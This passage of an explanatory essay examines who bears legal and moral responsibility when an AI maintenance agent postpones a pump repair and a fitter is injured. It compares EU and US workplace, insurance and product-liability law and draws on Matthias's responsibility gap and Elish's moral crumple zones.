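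Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object to the gap before August 2028. They describe a forklift truck that doesn't brake because its AI fails to recognise a person, and no record explains the failure. Manufacturers may use the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but standards can't create rights that the law does not contain. The objection is sound for AI with a safety function, but even the full AI Act might not have required a log for the agent that postponed the repair.

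The workplace duties, however, are already in force. A 1989 directive makes employers responsible for safety in every aspect of work, and a 2009 directive requires them to keep work equipment safe through adequate maintenance. Neither directive exempts repairs scheduled by software.

### The same accident in the United States

American law has no single counterpart to these rules. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the Act, also has specific standards for machine guards and for isolating machines during repair. A plant that holds large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals must correct equipment faults before further use or in a safe and timely way. These duties apply whether a person or a program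 set the repair date.

Compensation works much as in Germany. State insurance schemes for injured workers usually pay regardless of fault and, in return, bar most lawsuits against the employer. The fitter can still sue other companies, such as the pump maker and perhaps the plant, although some states also protect a company that hired the contractor from such suits.

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. To prove that a design was defective, the fitter would often have to show that a reasonable alternative design, such as a stronger guard or a check on part records, would have prevented the injury. Whether software counts as a product is less settled there than under the new European directive. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over the design of a chatbot app to proceed, but that ruling doesn't bind other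 courts.

The fitter would get documents more easily in the United States. Courts there routinely require each side to hand over relevant records, and can penalise a company that fails to preserve electronic evidence once it expects a lawsuit. The plant should therefore suspend automatic deletion of its logs on the day of the accident.

### Does automation leave nobody responsible?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the actions of a machine that learns, even when the logs are complete. He reasoned that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control, and that neither the maker nor the user of such a machine can fully predict its behaviour.

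The plant accident gives this argument little support. The plant could have foreseen that some part records were wrong, and it would probably have found a few by checking 100 pumps. It also chose to let the agent postpone repairs unless someone objected.

Blame is harder to assign when every record was right, the tests were thorough, and nobody can find why the agent postponed the repair. Nobody foresaw that particular error, but the plant knew that the software would sometimes make mistakes, and it is responsible for accepting their likely frequency. If that decision was reasonable, perhaps nobody deserves blame, as when a part that looked sound breaks from a hidden crack. The fitter would still receive compensation, because the accident insurance doesn't depend on blame.

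In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one with little control over what happened. She compares the operator, who takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the command to close.

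In a later, less clear-cut case, an Uber test car driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, but they also criticised Uber's weak safety procedures and its failure to guard against inattention. The driver was at fault but took a disproportionate share of the punishment, pleading guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

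The chemical plant's logs would make it easy to reach the outcome Elish describes. They contain the names of the planner who didn't object and the operator who left the pump running on day 22, but no name beside the rule that let the agent postpone repairs. Whether either person deserves blame depends on what they could see and do. If the screen showed only "repair scheduled", and the planner had 200 such notices that day, a careful person would probably have done the same. If the operator ignored clear instructions to stop any pump above 6 mm/s, some blame would be fair.

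The usual reply to the supposed gap is that existing duties bind whoever puts a machine to work. Ståhl and Romani take this position for new technology in general, holding those who design, make and deploy it accountable. The reply fits the accident well, since the plant had to maintain P-417 whether a planner, a formula or a language model chose the date. It is weaker on proof, because a duty is of limited use to a fitter who can't show how someone broke it. It also doesn't answer Elish, because a company can pay the compensation and the fine, then dismiss the operator and leave the software unchanged.

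The May guidance recommends that organisations define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies before agents begin work. For P-417, the maintenance manager could be responsible for the rule on postponing repairs, a production engineer for the load limits, and a records manager for the accuracy of part data. The log should list their names beside the permissions they granted, and each needs the authority to withdraw those permissions when the evidence changes.
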